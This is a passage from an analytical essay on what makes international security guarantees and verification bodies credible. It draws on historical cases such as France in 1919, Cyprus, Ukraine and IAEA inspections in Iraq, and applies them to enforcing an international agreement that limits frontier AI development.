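After the First World War, France wanted a frontier on the Rhine. Marshal Ferdinand Foch, who had commanded the Allied armies, argued that only control of the river would stop another German invasion. At the Paris Peace Conference in 1919, British Prime Minister David Lloyd George proposed that Britain and the United States guarantee France's existing border if France gave up this claim. French Prime Minister Georges Clemenceau accepted. In separate treaties, Britain and the United States promised to come "immediately" to France's assistance after any unprovoked German aggression.

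However, Britain's treaty, which Parliament approved in July 1919, would take effect only if the United States ratified the American one. The US Senate approved neither the American guarantee nor the Treaty of Versailles, the main peace treaty with Germany, so Britain's guarantee never took effect. If France had put each country's chance of ratifying at 70%, two separate promises with independent chances of ratification would have given it a 91% chance of at least one guarantor. By tying its promise to the American one, Britain reduced that chance to 70% at best.

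France had made its main concession before either guarantor was bound. It kept a temporary occupation of the Rhineland but did not get back the frontier it had traded away, and the failure helped to end Clemenceau's career. A government that dismantled its data centres in return for an AI guarantee would take the same risk if the guarantor's legislature had not yet voted on it.

A ratified guarantee might not have saved France. Foch objected that help from England or America could not arrive in time to prevent a complete defeat. In 1940, British troops were already in France when Germany attacked, and France still fell within six weeks. But a firm American commitment might have deterred Germany from attacking at all, as the guarantee's supporters had hoped.

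Ukraine got a weaker promise in 1994. The breakup of the Soviet Union had left it with the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal, although Moscow kept control of the launch codes. In the Budapest Memorandum, Ukraine agreed to give up the weapons, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders and not to threaten or use force against it. They also promised to consult if questions arose about these commitments, and to seek UN Security Council action if Ukraine suffered aggression involving nuclear weapons. The text ran to a page and a half, according to Khaleej Times' *Ukraine cannot risk another Budapest Memorandum as Trump delays guarantees* (2026). The last warheads had left for Russia by 1996.

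Russia broke its promises in the Budapest Memorandum when it annexed Crimea in 2014, and again when it launched its full invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The United States and Britain responded with sanctions, and after 2022 with large amounts of weapons and money, but they did not send troops, which the memorandum did not require. They had mainly promised not to attack or coerce Ukraine themselves, and they kept that promise. The clause on the Security Council offered Ukraine little protection, because Russia has a veto there. The case therefore mainly illustrates that a state can make an irreversible concession in return for a promise that includes no duty to defend it. It is poor evidence that guarantors like the United States and Britain break their word.

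An opinion article in the Khaleej Times argues that governments elsewhere are drawing lessons from Ukraine, and cites Iranian lawmakers who want to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. This is plausible, but the United States and Israel began striking Iran in February 2026, which gave those lawmakers a more direct reason. It is therefore hard to tell from this case how much one broken promise damages trust in the next.

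### Cyprus, where one guarantor invaded

When Cyprus became independent from Britain in 1960, Greece backed its Greek majority and Turkey its Turkish minority, and many Greek Cypriots wanted union with Greece. The Treaty of Guarantee required Cyprus to stay independent and keep its constitution, which divided power between the two communities. Greece, Turkey and Britain guaranteed the country's independence and constitution. If anyone broke the treaty, the three would consult. If they could not agree on joint action, each reserved the right to act alone, but only to restore the order the treaty had set up.

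In July 1974 the military government in Athens backed a coup in Cyprus by officers who favoured union with Greece, so one guarantor had attacked the order it was supposed to protect. Turkey asked Britain, which had two sovereign military bases on the island, to act jointly, but Britain declined. Turkey then invaded on 20 July, claiming its right under the treaty. Within days, both the coup government and the military government in Athens had fallen. Turkey nevertheless launched a second offensive in August that left it holding about 36% of the island, and Cyprus has been divided ever since.

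Turkey had a serious argument for the first landing, because Turkish Cypriots had reason to fear the leaders of the coup and consultation had failed. Its defenders could add that the constitutional order of 1960 had already broken down in 1963, when Turkish Cypriots left the government amid communal fighting. But that breakdown does not explain how partition would restore the order, especially as the treaty prohibited any activity promoting partition. Most legal scholars consider the invasion unlawful. Some point out that the treaty did not mention military force, and that a clause permitting an invasion would have conflicted with the UN Charter anyway. The Security Council demanded an end to the intervention on the day it began.

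The treaty gave each guarantor a right to act alone but no clear duty to do so. Turkey could therefore cite the treaty when it invaded, and Britain could stay out without plainly breaking it. Even so, Britain's is the closest of these cases to a guarantor failing to act on a duty, because it had guaranteed the independence and security of Cyprus in its own name and had forces on the island. How much it legally owed beyond consultation remains arguable.

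A better-drafted clause could have required a guarantor to leave by a set date, or let a neutral body decide when its task was done. Neither provision would have forced Turkey out, but its claim to be enforcing the treaty would have been harder to defend. The same problem could arise with AI, because a guarantor with the right to shut down a violator's data centres would have a pretext to cripple a competitor.

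### What Ukraine's partners are offering now

Ukraine wants its next security guarantee to be much more specific than the Budapest Memorandum. In UA.News' *Zelenskyy explained what security guarantees the U.S. should provide to Ukraine*, President Volodymyr Zelensky defines a real guarantee as a written commitment that "If Putin attacks Ukraine, Trump will attack Putin". He also wants the US Congress to approve it.

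In December 2025, Trump's envoys Jared Kushner and Steve Witkoff offered Ukraine guarantees modelled on NATO's Article 5. American officials said the offer would go to the Senate, according to the Khaleej Times. On 6 January 2026, more than 30 countries, known as the Coalition of the Willing, met in Paris and promised "politically and legally binding guarantees" once there was a peace agreement. According to RFE/RL's *Ukraine's Allies Pledge 'Robust' Security Guarantees After Russian War Ends*, the plan includes a US-led mission to monitor the ceasefire, a multinational force and binding commitments to support Ukraine if Russia attacks again. Officials mentioned a force of 15,000 to 30,000 troops, mostly French and British.

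That would be a strong guarantee by the troop threshold in Walter's study of civil wars, though the opponent is a nuclear power with a very large army. The commitments were loose. They "may include" military force, intelligence, diplomacy or further sanctions, so a guarantor could respond to an invasion with sanctions alone and claim to have kept its word. A draft had also committed Washington to support the force "in case of a new attack", but Modern Ghana's *US backs security guarantees for Ukraine at summit of Kyiv's allies* reports that the final text left this out. Zelensky said the documents were ready and still expected the parties to sign them soon, according to Mint's *US for first time backs strong security guarantees to shield Ukraine*.

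Eleven months later, none of these guarantees is in force. In July the coalition's leaders confirmed that they would activate the guarantees only once a ceasefire had begun, according to the British Prime Minister's Office's *Statement of the co-chairs of the Coalition of the Willing* (2026). The leaders of Germany, France, Britain and Ukraine listed what the guarantees "could include" in a declaration of 19 November, published by the German government (Bundesregierung) as *Joint Statement* (2026). One item was a legally binding commitment to "take measures to restore peace and security" after a future Russian attack, "subject to national procedures". The leaders did not say which measures, and national parliaments may still have to approve them.

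Tying the guarantees to a ceasefire lets Russia delay them by continuing to fight, though troops who arrived earlier would enter an active war. Russia has also objected to the content of the guarantees. Its deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, rejected any "quasi membership" of NATO for Ukraine, a day after Kushner had said the Russians were comfortable with the idea. The Romanian article *Ginerele lui Trump confirmă* relays a possible compromise described by the Washington Post's sources. Putin would accept guarantees like Article 5 if American and European troops stayed out of Ukraine, and NATO could send forces in after a new attack. This would remove the tripwire, because guarantors would be deciding whether to enter a war rather than whether to abandon troops already there.

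The United States has ruled out stationing its own troops or building bases in Ukraine, as the Kyiv Independent's *Security guarantees 'taking on more concrete form,' Zelensky says* notes. Kushner wrote in a post, reproduced in English in Antena 3's *Jared Kushner anunță că Trump e dispus să ofere Ucrainei garanții*, that Trump would approve a guarantee only if it clearly served American interests and if other arrangements made it "highly unlikely that the guarantee would ever be invoked". In one sense any sensible guarantor wants this, since a guarantee that successfully deters an attack is never invoked. But it may also mean that Washington will give the guarantee only when Ukraine is least likely to need it.

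Trump has since put the question off, saying on 20 November that he did not want to discuss guarantees "because we got to get a deal first", according to Cyprus Mail's *Trump cites good talks with Putin on Ukraine* (2026). There is a case for this order, because a guarantor can hardly judge the risk of defending a settlement before it knows the terms. But for Ukraine the order resembles that of 1919, because it would have to settle on territory and the size of its army before learning whether the United States was obliged to defend the result.

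At the start of December 2026, Ukraine had a plan for a security guarantee but not yet the guarantee itself. Zelensky said on 30 November that the options were becoming more concrete, but that he had yet to see written commitments to Ukraine's sovereignty and territorial integrity. UNN's *Security Guarantees for Ukraine* (2026) reported that two days later NATO Secretary General Mark Rutte said the United States would take part in the guarantees, but did not explain how they would work or what Washington would commit to.

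### Guarantors that would act, and what they wanted

Walter set three conditions for a believable guarantor: it must have an interest of its own, have enough force, and have already shown its resolve at some sacrifice. The table applies these conditions to these cases. The entries are judgements, and those on interest are the most open to dispute.

| Guarantor | Own interest | Enough force | Resolve shown beforehand |
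|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, for Belgium in 1914 | Met | Partly: a strong navy but a small army | Missing |
| Britain and the United States, for France in 1919 | Met for Britain, disputed in Washington | Met | Missing: no American ratification |
| Turkey, for Cyprus in 1974 | Met | Met | Met: it had threatened to invade in the 1960s |
| Britain, for Cyprus in 1974 | Weak beyond its bases | Probably met | Missing |
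| Britain and the United States, for Ukraine after 1994 | Too weak to fight Russia | Met only at the risk of nuclear war | Missing |
| European coalition, for Ukraine now | Met | Doubtful without American support | Partly: military exercises, mostly in Poland |
| United States, for Ukraine now | Depends on Trump's judgement | Met, with the same nuclear risk | Missing so far |

Turkey is the only guarantor that met all three conditions, and it partitioned Cyprus, whose territorial integrity it had guaranteed. The conditions help predict whether a guarantor will act, but parties have to judge separately whether it will pursue the agreement's aims when it does.

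This table can't show how often guarantees fail, because the cases are few and are famous largely because something went wrong. A guarantee that deters an attack leaves little evidence, since a government that considers an invasion and decides against it has no reason to say so. No power invaded Belgium between 1839 and 1914. That may be largely because of the guarantee, or the powers may have had no strong reason to invade until Germany planned its march on Paris. To estimate how often guarantees work, a researcher would need a list of all of them, including those that nobody challenged, and some way to tell which protected states were in danger.

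All the violations were also easy to see. Nobody had to prove that German troops were in Belgium or Turkish troops in Cyprus, so the guarantors only had to decide how to respond. A guarantor of an AI agreement might first have to decide whether a secret training run had taken place, and a reluctant one could use any doubt about the evidence as a reason to wait.

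## Who could guarantee an AI agreement

No outside state could overpower the United States or China, which both have nuclear weapons and together account for close to half of the world's military spending. Britain could back the settlement in Zimbabwe because it was far stronger than either side there. A guarantor of that kind may therefore be available to smaller parties, but not to the two states whose compliance matters most.

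Still, a guarantor only has to make cheating a bad bet, not win a war. Suppose a violation would bring the cheater 10 points, the chance of timely exposure is 80%, and outsiders would act half the time. By the earlier condition, the threatened loss has to be at least 10 / (0.8 × 0.5) = 25 points. If the wronged superpower could inflict 15 of that itself, its partners would need to add only 10. But if the prize is a permanent lead worth 100 points, the required loss is 250, which is probably more than trade sanctions could inflict.

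The table rates four possible guarantors on Walter's conditions of interest, power and visible resolve. The ratings are judgements. Power has two columns because whether a guarantor has enough of it depends heavily on who the violator is.

| Candidate | Own interest in a limit | Power over the US or China | Power over other states | Resolve shown so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | Divided among its members | None, because each has a veto | Binding sanctions | Sanctions on North Korea and Iran |
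| Coalition of middle powers | Strong | Mostly trade measures | Moderate | A joint statement |
| States that supply the chip industry | Mixed, since they profit from AI | Large but slow | Very large | Export controls on China, none on the US |
| US and China together | Strong only if both fear the technology | Each over the other, at the risk of nuclear war | Overwhelming | None as a pair |

### The Security Council and the veto

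The UN Security Council has the strongest legal powers of the four, because it can impose binding sanctions and authorise force. Either decision needs nine of its fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can block it. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or force. The United States or China could therefore veto any penalty for its own violation or a partner's.

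The Council has sometimes acted against other states. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite the sanctions it imposed on North Korea after the nuclear test of 2006. The Council could impose them even though North Korea had already left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But North Korea kept its weapons, because the sanctions harmed it less than giving them up would have.

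Diplomats found one way around the veto in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The Security Council lifted its sanctions, but if a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto of that vote would therefore restore the sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, though Russia and China refused to recognise the result. An AI agreement could copy it, but the United States and China, unlike Iran, have vetoes. Each would have to give up in advance its power to block penalties against itself, and other governments would still have to apply those penalties to one of their largest trading partners.

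### Middle powers

The governments behind September's Call for Control of Frontier AI Models have a clearer interest in a cap. An AI disaster would harm them too, and few of them have a company near the frontier that a cap would hold back. Their leverage is mostly commercial. The European Union, for example, could ban the sale of any model whose developer had exceeded the cap, which would shut an American company out of a large market.

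They probably would not do this to Washington. The European plan to guarantee Ukraine's security still depends on American support, and a government that needs American help against Russia will hesitate to start a trade war over an AI training run. European governments do not depend on China militarily, but their trade with China is also large.

They could make the threat more believable by passing the ban in advance, to take effect automatically if an agreed body reports a breach. Governments would then have to vote to spare the violator. This would meet Walter's third condition better than a joint statement does, although a parliament can repeal a ban under pressure. Even a reliable ban might only add to the wronged superpower's own response.

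### States that supply the chip industry

A few countries control steps in chip production that no one else can yet do as well. According to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, American companies, above all Nvidia, design the vast majority of AI chips. The researchers say the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the processors, in only a couple of plants. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that etch the smallest circuits. Two South Korean companies and one American company dominate the market for the memory these chips need.

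In theory, this gives Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea leverage over the United States as well as China, but they could hardly use it against the United States. If TSMC stopped deliveries, Nvidia could not replace it for years. But Taiwan relies on American arms and hopes for American help if China attacks. South Korea and the Netherlands are American allies, and ASML's most advanced machines contain light sources from its subsidiary in San Diego, so the United States could retaliate by cutting off a component the machines need. TSMC also makes some advanced chips in Arizona, where American law applies.

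Threatening to cut off supplies to Beijing is politically easier, but the suppliers already withhold much of what they could threaten to cut off. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship extreme ultraviolet machines to China. The suppliers would have to relax this ban in return for compliance before they could use it to penalise China for breaking an AI agreement. Beijing is also unlikely to accept Taiwan as a guarantor, since it does not recognise Taiwan as a state.

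Cutting off the supply of chips works slowly against either country, because the chips it already has keep running. If a violator lost a fifth of its chips to wear each year and needed one year to reach an irreversible lead, it would still have 80% of them when it got there. Better methods also reduce the number of chips a violator needs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation required for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run to reach the same capability would need one twenty-seventh as much computation after three years.

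These limits matter less for a country with few chips of its own. It would have no stock to fall back on, and MIRI argues that a coalition of the United States, China and their close allies could make it virtually impossible for anyone outside it to produce the most advanced AI hardware.

### Washington and Beijing as joint guarantors

Scher and colleagues build their agreement on this combined power. They want to prevent anyone from creating artificial superintelligence until developers can do so safely, which they think might take decades. They define superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Their draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations (single calculations), about a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, required. Runs above 10²² operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.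 Outside monitored facilities, nobody may keep a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

In MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an Executive Council governs the agreement, and its members are "initially and perhaps ultimately" only the United States and China. A technical body does the daily work, but either country can veto its decisions.

A state accused of a breach has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If doubts remain, the Council can order a challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a suspected site), and the host state must open the site within 24 hours. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", the draft's term for forcible measures.

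This works as a joint guarantee against third countries. But the Council decides by consensus, and the draft makes no exception for a member accused of cheating, so each of the two main parties can block any case the other brings against it. If China suspected a secret American training run, for example, it would need American consent both to inspect the site and to find a violation.

The draft avoids this deadlock by letting a single party act. If a state has "credible evidence" that someone is pursuing superintelligence in breach of the rules, or is about to, it may take Protective Actions without waiting for the Council. Except in emergencies, it should first try milder steps such as trade sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that it may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips, or destroy the hardware by military force. It has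 to publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and it may not annex territory or try to change the regime. The other parties promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews the action afterwards.

The Council is a collective guarantor, like the powers that promised to protect Luxembourg in 1867, while Protective Actions resemble the right each guarantor of Cyprus had to act alone. As in Cyprus, this right carries no duty to act, so a party that kept the cap could not demand that anyone else strike a violator. The later review would offer little protection against abuse by the two most powerful members, because the state that carried out the strike would have to agree that it was wrong.

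MIRI proposes to offer states that stay outside the agreement access to the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial uses, and to have richer members share the cost of monitoring. States that still refuse to join would lose access to AI chips and chip-making equipment, and members would ban imports of their AI services. Members would also have to stop their citizens from funding, teaching or assisting banned research abroad, which is meant to prevent a member from cheating through a laboratory in a non-member's territory. A non-member that moved towards superintelligence anyway, including a state that had formally withdrawn, would face the same escalating measures as a member, up to the destruction of its hardware.

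### The case for the design, and where it is weakest

The authors argue that if superintelligence would kill everyone regardless of who built it, each superpower has a self-interested reason to stop the other and every third country from building it, so no outsider has to supply the motive. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction should be reason enough. They also argue that a narrower deal would fail because countries outside it would catch up. They estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would last perhaps a couple of years before a third country did.

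To show that rivals can cooperate on this scale, MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) lists seven wartime alliances between former or current enemies, including the Allies of the Second World War and the united front of Chinese Nationalists and Communists against Japan. By the essay's dates, none lasted longer than ten years, so a halt of several decades would have to outlast them all. MIRI accepts that coalitions last only as long as the threat, and it could reply that most of these ended because they had won. But the Chinese front was breaking down in 1941, when Nationalist troops attacked a Communist army while Japan still occupied much of the country.

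The design also depends on a belief that the two governments do not share at present. The authors wrote that, as of mid-2025, neither was worried enough to stop. If Washington thinks that superintelligence would be controllable and would secure American dominance, Walter's condition of interest is not met, and nobody can force the United States back into the agreement. The authors propose proceeding in stages, beginning with declarations, secure channels between officials and advance notice of large training runs. The incident channel that the two countries agreed in September resembles one of these early steps, though it imposes no limits.

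Even if both governments accepted the danger, the promise not to retaliate would be hard to believe. A state whose data centres had just been bombed would have strong reason to call the evidence false, especially if it was false. The draft's rationale for the clause is that explicit rules deter violations better than unstated threats and also make abuse harder. That is reasonable for a weak violator. Between nuclear powers, each side's willingness to strike depends on its guess about the other's reaction, and a treaty clause may change that guess very little. Non-members will not have made the promise at all. The draft justifies strikes on them as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and a training run is not one in any ordinary sense.

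Others worry that tracking researchers and chips would help authoritarian governments. In the published version, Scher and colleagues concede the risk but argue that a race is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They also acknowledge that letting existing chips keep running shortens the breakout time, which could be a decade or more if states dismantled their chips and factories. They chose the milder version to keep today's AI services available, but it makes enforcement more important because other parties would have less time to decide whether to strike.

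MIRI also acknowledges that the agreement could break down if a member sees an outsider racing, doubts that the others will stop it, and abandons the cap to race too. The joint guarantee therefore has to be credible to the members as well as to the states it threatens.

### Sabotage by the rivals themselves

If the parties would have to enforce an agreement against each other anyway, the threat of enforcement might deter them even without an agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed this idea as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a regime in which rivals respond to any state's bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked.

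The argument has three premises. A state that alone possessed superintelligence could dominate all others, perhaps even by neutralising their nuclear weapons. Its rivals could not trust it to refrain, so they would rather disrupt the project than wait. They can do so because frontier training requires huge, hot data centres that are hard to hide underground, depends on fragile supply chains and happens at companies with weak security. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend all three premises in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They also want states to agree on a ladder of responses, talk regularly about what would provoke them and accept some verification, so that the threat leads to restraint instead of war.

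Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) has been compared to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Iran's case shows that states will sabotage a technology they fear. The United States and Israel reportedly destroyed Iranian centrifuges with the Stuxnet computer worm in 2010, and both bombed nuclear sites in June 2025. But American and Israeli strikes resumed in February 2026, so the earlier attacks had not resolved the dispute. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The precedent is therefore weak evidence of what the United States would do to a Chinese data centre, or China to an American one.

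Critics doubt that sabotage would deter a determined rival even if it worked. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND pointed out that a state that halts its programme loses it, and a state that suffers sabotage also loses it, so the penalty for trying is small. Let *G* be the gain from a successful bid, *C* the extra loss from a failed one, and *s* the chance that a rival detects and disables the project in time. Trying is a bad bet only if

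*s* ≥ *G* / (*G* + *C*).

If *G* is 50 and *C* is 10, *s* has to be at least 83%. A rival with a 90% chance of noticing the project, a 90% chance of deciding to act and a 90% chance of succeeding would stop it only 73% of the time, which is not enough.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state that goes ahead. That state would have to spend money protecting its data centres, which would slow it down, and its defiance would justify harsher measures. In the formula, harsher measures raise *C*, and if *C* reaches 50, the requirement falls to 50%. But harsher measures also bring the two sides closer to war, so the rival may be less willing to use them, and *s* may fall too.

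### Whether rivals can see enough to act

Sabotage has to come after a rival's project becomes dangerous and before it succeeds, so the saboteur needs good information about the rival's secrets. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that the United States or China could get it. Spies can count chips and data centres, but they cannot photograph a new algorithm, which may matter more. DeepSeek-R1 apparently surprised senior American officials because it needed far less hardware than they expected. Progress may also come in sudden jumps, at any of a dozen or more companies with several sites each. Spying creates suspicion, because the secrets that reveal a rival's progress are also worth stealing.

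False alarms and missed threats would both be dangerous. If the United States saw China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistook this for a bid to build superintelligence, it might attack a harmless project. If it missed a new type of model, it might not act at all. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 of every 100 suspicious projects are real bids, and that intelligence agencies raise the alarm for 90% of the real ones and 10% of the harmless ones. They would raise about 14 alarms, of which 9 or 10 would be false. A government that knew this might wait for better evidence, unless it feared being attacked first.

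Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They think the clearest warning sign is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the MIRI agreement, had objected that this stage might last only days or weeks. They respond that most projections put it at months to years, and that states could choose an earlier line if it proved shorter. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney compared MAIM unfavourably with nuclear deterrence. Wildeford notes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that an attack is a clear line in nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja think some vagueness is tolerable. They observe that nobody has taken down the American power grid by cyberattack, although the United States has never specified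 exactly which attack would bring a nuclear response.

They are right that MAIM did not create the information problem, but MAIM makes solving it more important, because a state would have to decide whether to bomb a rival whose progress it cannot see clearly. The power grid is also an imperfect comparison, since a blackout is obvious once it happens, while a government could run automated research inside ordinary-looking data centres. Their better reply is that the threat of sabotage might push states to accept inspections. If it did, MAIM would be more a route to a verified agreement than a substitute for one. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that earlier calls to destroy rogue data centres relied on a similar assumption, that there must be a stage of progress that others can both detect and interrupt before it is too late.

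In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher conclude that mutual sabotage is stable only if each side has enough visibility into the other and enough ability to disrupt it, and note that states could increase both. To do so, a state would have to leave its own most valuable projects exposed, which its military and companies would resist. If both sides protect their projects instead, the milder forms of sabotage stop working first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that deterrence would then depend only on the threat of missile strikes.

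## What makes a verification body's findings trusted

Rival governments that cannot see into each other's AI projects could let an outside body inspect both sides. Inspections would replace some of the guesswork of spying, but only if each government believed the body's reports, including unwelcome ones. Governments have sometimes believed nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors, but have at other times not believed them even when they were right.

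### What gives a finding weight

A verification body needs a legal right of access to the places where a violation could happen, so that a host cannot refuse a visit when it has something to hide. It also needs enough technical skill to recognise a violation early. The IAEA, for example, aims to detect within one month if a state diverts separated plutonium, which the state could turn into a bomb within weeks.

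Governments grant access more readily to a body that handles their secrets securely. The IAEA's standard inspection agreement requires the agency to protect commercial and industrial secrets, and Scher and colleagues cite that agreement as a precedent for the confidentiality rules in their draft AI treaty.

Independence depends largely on who appoints the body's leaders and who pays for it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, has had trouble with both. In 2002 its members dismissed their director-general, José Bustani, by 48 votes to 7 after a campaign by the United States, the largest contributor. The United States accused him of mismanagement, while Bustani said it wanted him removed because he was trying to bring Iraq into the OPCW, which would have complicated the case for war. An international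 tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. In November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its $91 million budget, largely because of unpaid American dues, and planned to pause some work in December, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026).

When a verification body publishes its standard of evidence, everyone knows beforehand how sure it has to be before it accuses a state. The OPCW's investigators need "reasonable grounds to believe" that a party used chemical weapons, a lower standard than a criminal court would require.

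Finally, the accused state should not be able to block an investigation or a finding. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a challenge inspection of another. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council, or 31 states, vote within 12 hours to stop it. The accused state cannot vote. By contrast, the commission that oversaw the New START nuclear treaty needed the agreement of both the United States and Russia. The OPCW's rule is better in principle, but no state has ever requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows whether a powerful state would let inspectors in.

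Independence can matter more than good instruments, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival is cheating, and then a verification body accuses that rival. If the body catches 80% of cheats and wrongly accuses 2% of innocent states, the government should be about 91% sure that the rival is cheating. But if the government thinks there is a 30% chance that someone controls the body and would have made it accuse the rival regardless, it should be only about 41% sure. Giving the body perfect instruments would raise this to just 45%.

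### Why inspectors seldom punish

The division of work between the IAEA and the Security Council is typical, as the table shows.

| Body | Where it can inspect | Who decides there was a breach | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Mainly declared nuclear sites, and more places in states that accept extra rules | Board of 35 states, by majority | UN Security Council |
| UN inspectors in Iraq, 2002–03 | Anywhere in the country | UN Security Council | UN Security Council |
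| OPCW | Declared sites, and others by challenge inspection | Its member states, by two-thirds majority | Members can suspend rights; the Security Council can do more |
| Nuclear test-ban organisation | Nowhere yet; it monitors from a distance | Each government for itself | Nobody under the treaty yet |

A government is more willing to admit inspectors who cannot also penalize it. Separating inspection from punishment helps the inspectors too, because if their report automatically triggered sanctions, every government with a stake in the result would pressure them before they wrote it. Sanctions also require governments to stop their own companies from trading with the sanctioned country, and few governments would leave that decision to international officials.

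Handing findings to the Security Council delays a response and makes it less certain. Inspectors only have to decide whether a state broke a rule, while the Council also considers whether a response is worth the trouble and whose ally the violator is. *Governing dual-use technologies*, a set of case studies by Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), attributes the deadlock over Syria's chemical weapons to this dependence on the Council. A good verification body may therefore make timely exposure more likely while the chance that anyone then acts stays close to zero.

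### What the IAEA missed in Iraq and caught in North Korea

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors in Iraq mostly checked the nuclear material that the government had declared. They visited the Tuwaitha research centre about twice a year and found nothing wrong, while Iraqi scientists worked on a bomb programme in other buildings there and at other sites. After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. In June 1991, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as a team photographed trucks carrying away enrichment equipment. With help from intelligence agencies and defectors, the inspectors eventually uncovered a programme that employed thousands of people.

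The agency could check that Iraq's declaration was correct, but not that it was complete. Its Board confirmed in 1992 that inspectors should also look for undeclared material, and in 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol. States that accept the Protocol declare more of their nuclear activities and let inspectors visit more places at short notice. They also allow environmental sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces and test the dust for traces of nuclear material. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) draws on the same two tests, correctness and completeness, for its framework.

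The IAEA learned from Iraq that a clean report covers only the places inspectors had a right to inspect. The Iraq case is weaker evidence that a powerful state would ever grant such rights, because Iraq accepted unlimited inspections only after a military defeat. The Additional Protocol applies only to states that agree to it, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) also notes.

North Korea tested the new approach almost at once. In 1992 it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion, but the inspectors' samples indicated that it had separated plutonium more than once. When the IAEA asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Three weeks later, the IAEA's Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which urged it to comply.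 China opposed sanctions, and the Council imposed none.

The inspectors had done their job, and the finding set off the crisis that led to a 1994 deal with the United States, under which North Korea froze its plutonium production for eight years. But the handover did not stop North Korea from leaving the treaty in 2003 and testing a bomb in October 2006, more than thirteen years after the Board's report.

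### Why accurate inspectors did not settle the Iraq dispute

The first UN team that searched Iraq for chemical and biological weapons, UNSCOM, destroyed large stocks between 1991 and 1998. But governments lent it most of its experts, and American officials later acknowledged that US intelligence had used the team as cover to spy on Iraq. Iraq had obstructed UNSCOM for years, and the spying gave it a genuine grievance to cite. The Security Council later replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC and made the new team's inspectors UN employees.

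UNMOVIC, under the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, and the IAEA, under Mohamed ElBaradei, began inspections in Iraq in November 2002. Within four months UNMOVIC had carried out more than 700 inspections at about 400 sites. On 7 March 2003 ElBaradei told the Security Council that his inspectors had seen no sign of a revived nuclear programme, and that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries. Blix had found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons. Iraq was destroying missiles that exceeded the UN's range limit, and it could not account for old supplies of anthrax and nerve agent. Blix asked for several more months, but the United States and its allies invaded on 20 March. The American-led Iraq Survey Group later found no stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

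The reports did not settle the matter partly because governments started from different beliefs. Suppose inspectors had a 60% chance of finding hidden weapons if Iraq had any. After a search that found nothing, a government that had been 50% sure of the weapons should lower its estimate to about 29%, while one that had been 90% sure should still be 78% sure. The same report could therefore reassure France and leave the United States convinced that Iraq had weapons. The unexplained anthrax made this worse, since it could mean either hidden weapons or lost paperwork. Some American officials also wanted to remove Saddam Hussein whatever the inspectors found.

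Defenders of the invasion reasonably pointed out that Iraq readmitted inspectors only when the United States threatened war, and that Washington could not keep an invasion force in the desert indefinitely. The Iraq Survey Group also concluded that Saddam had hoped to rebuild his weapons programmes once sanctions ended. Even so, the inspectors were more accurate than the American and British intelligence services. But they had no prior agreement on how much searching without result would count as compliance. An AI agreement would also need to settle this, because a government can never show that it has no secret training run anywhere.

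### How the OPCW came to name perpetrators

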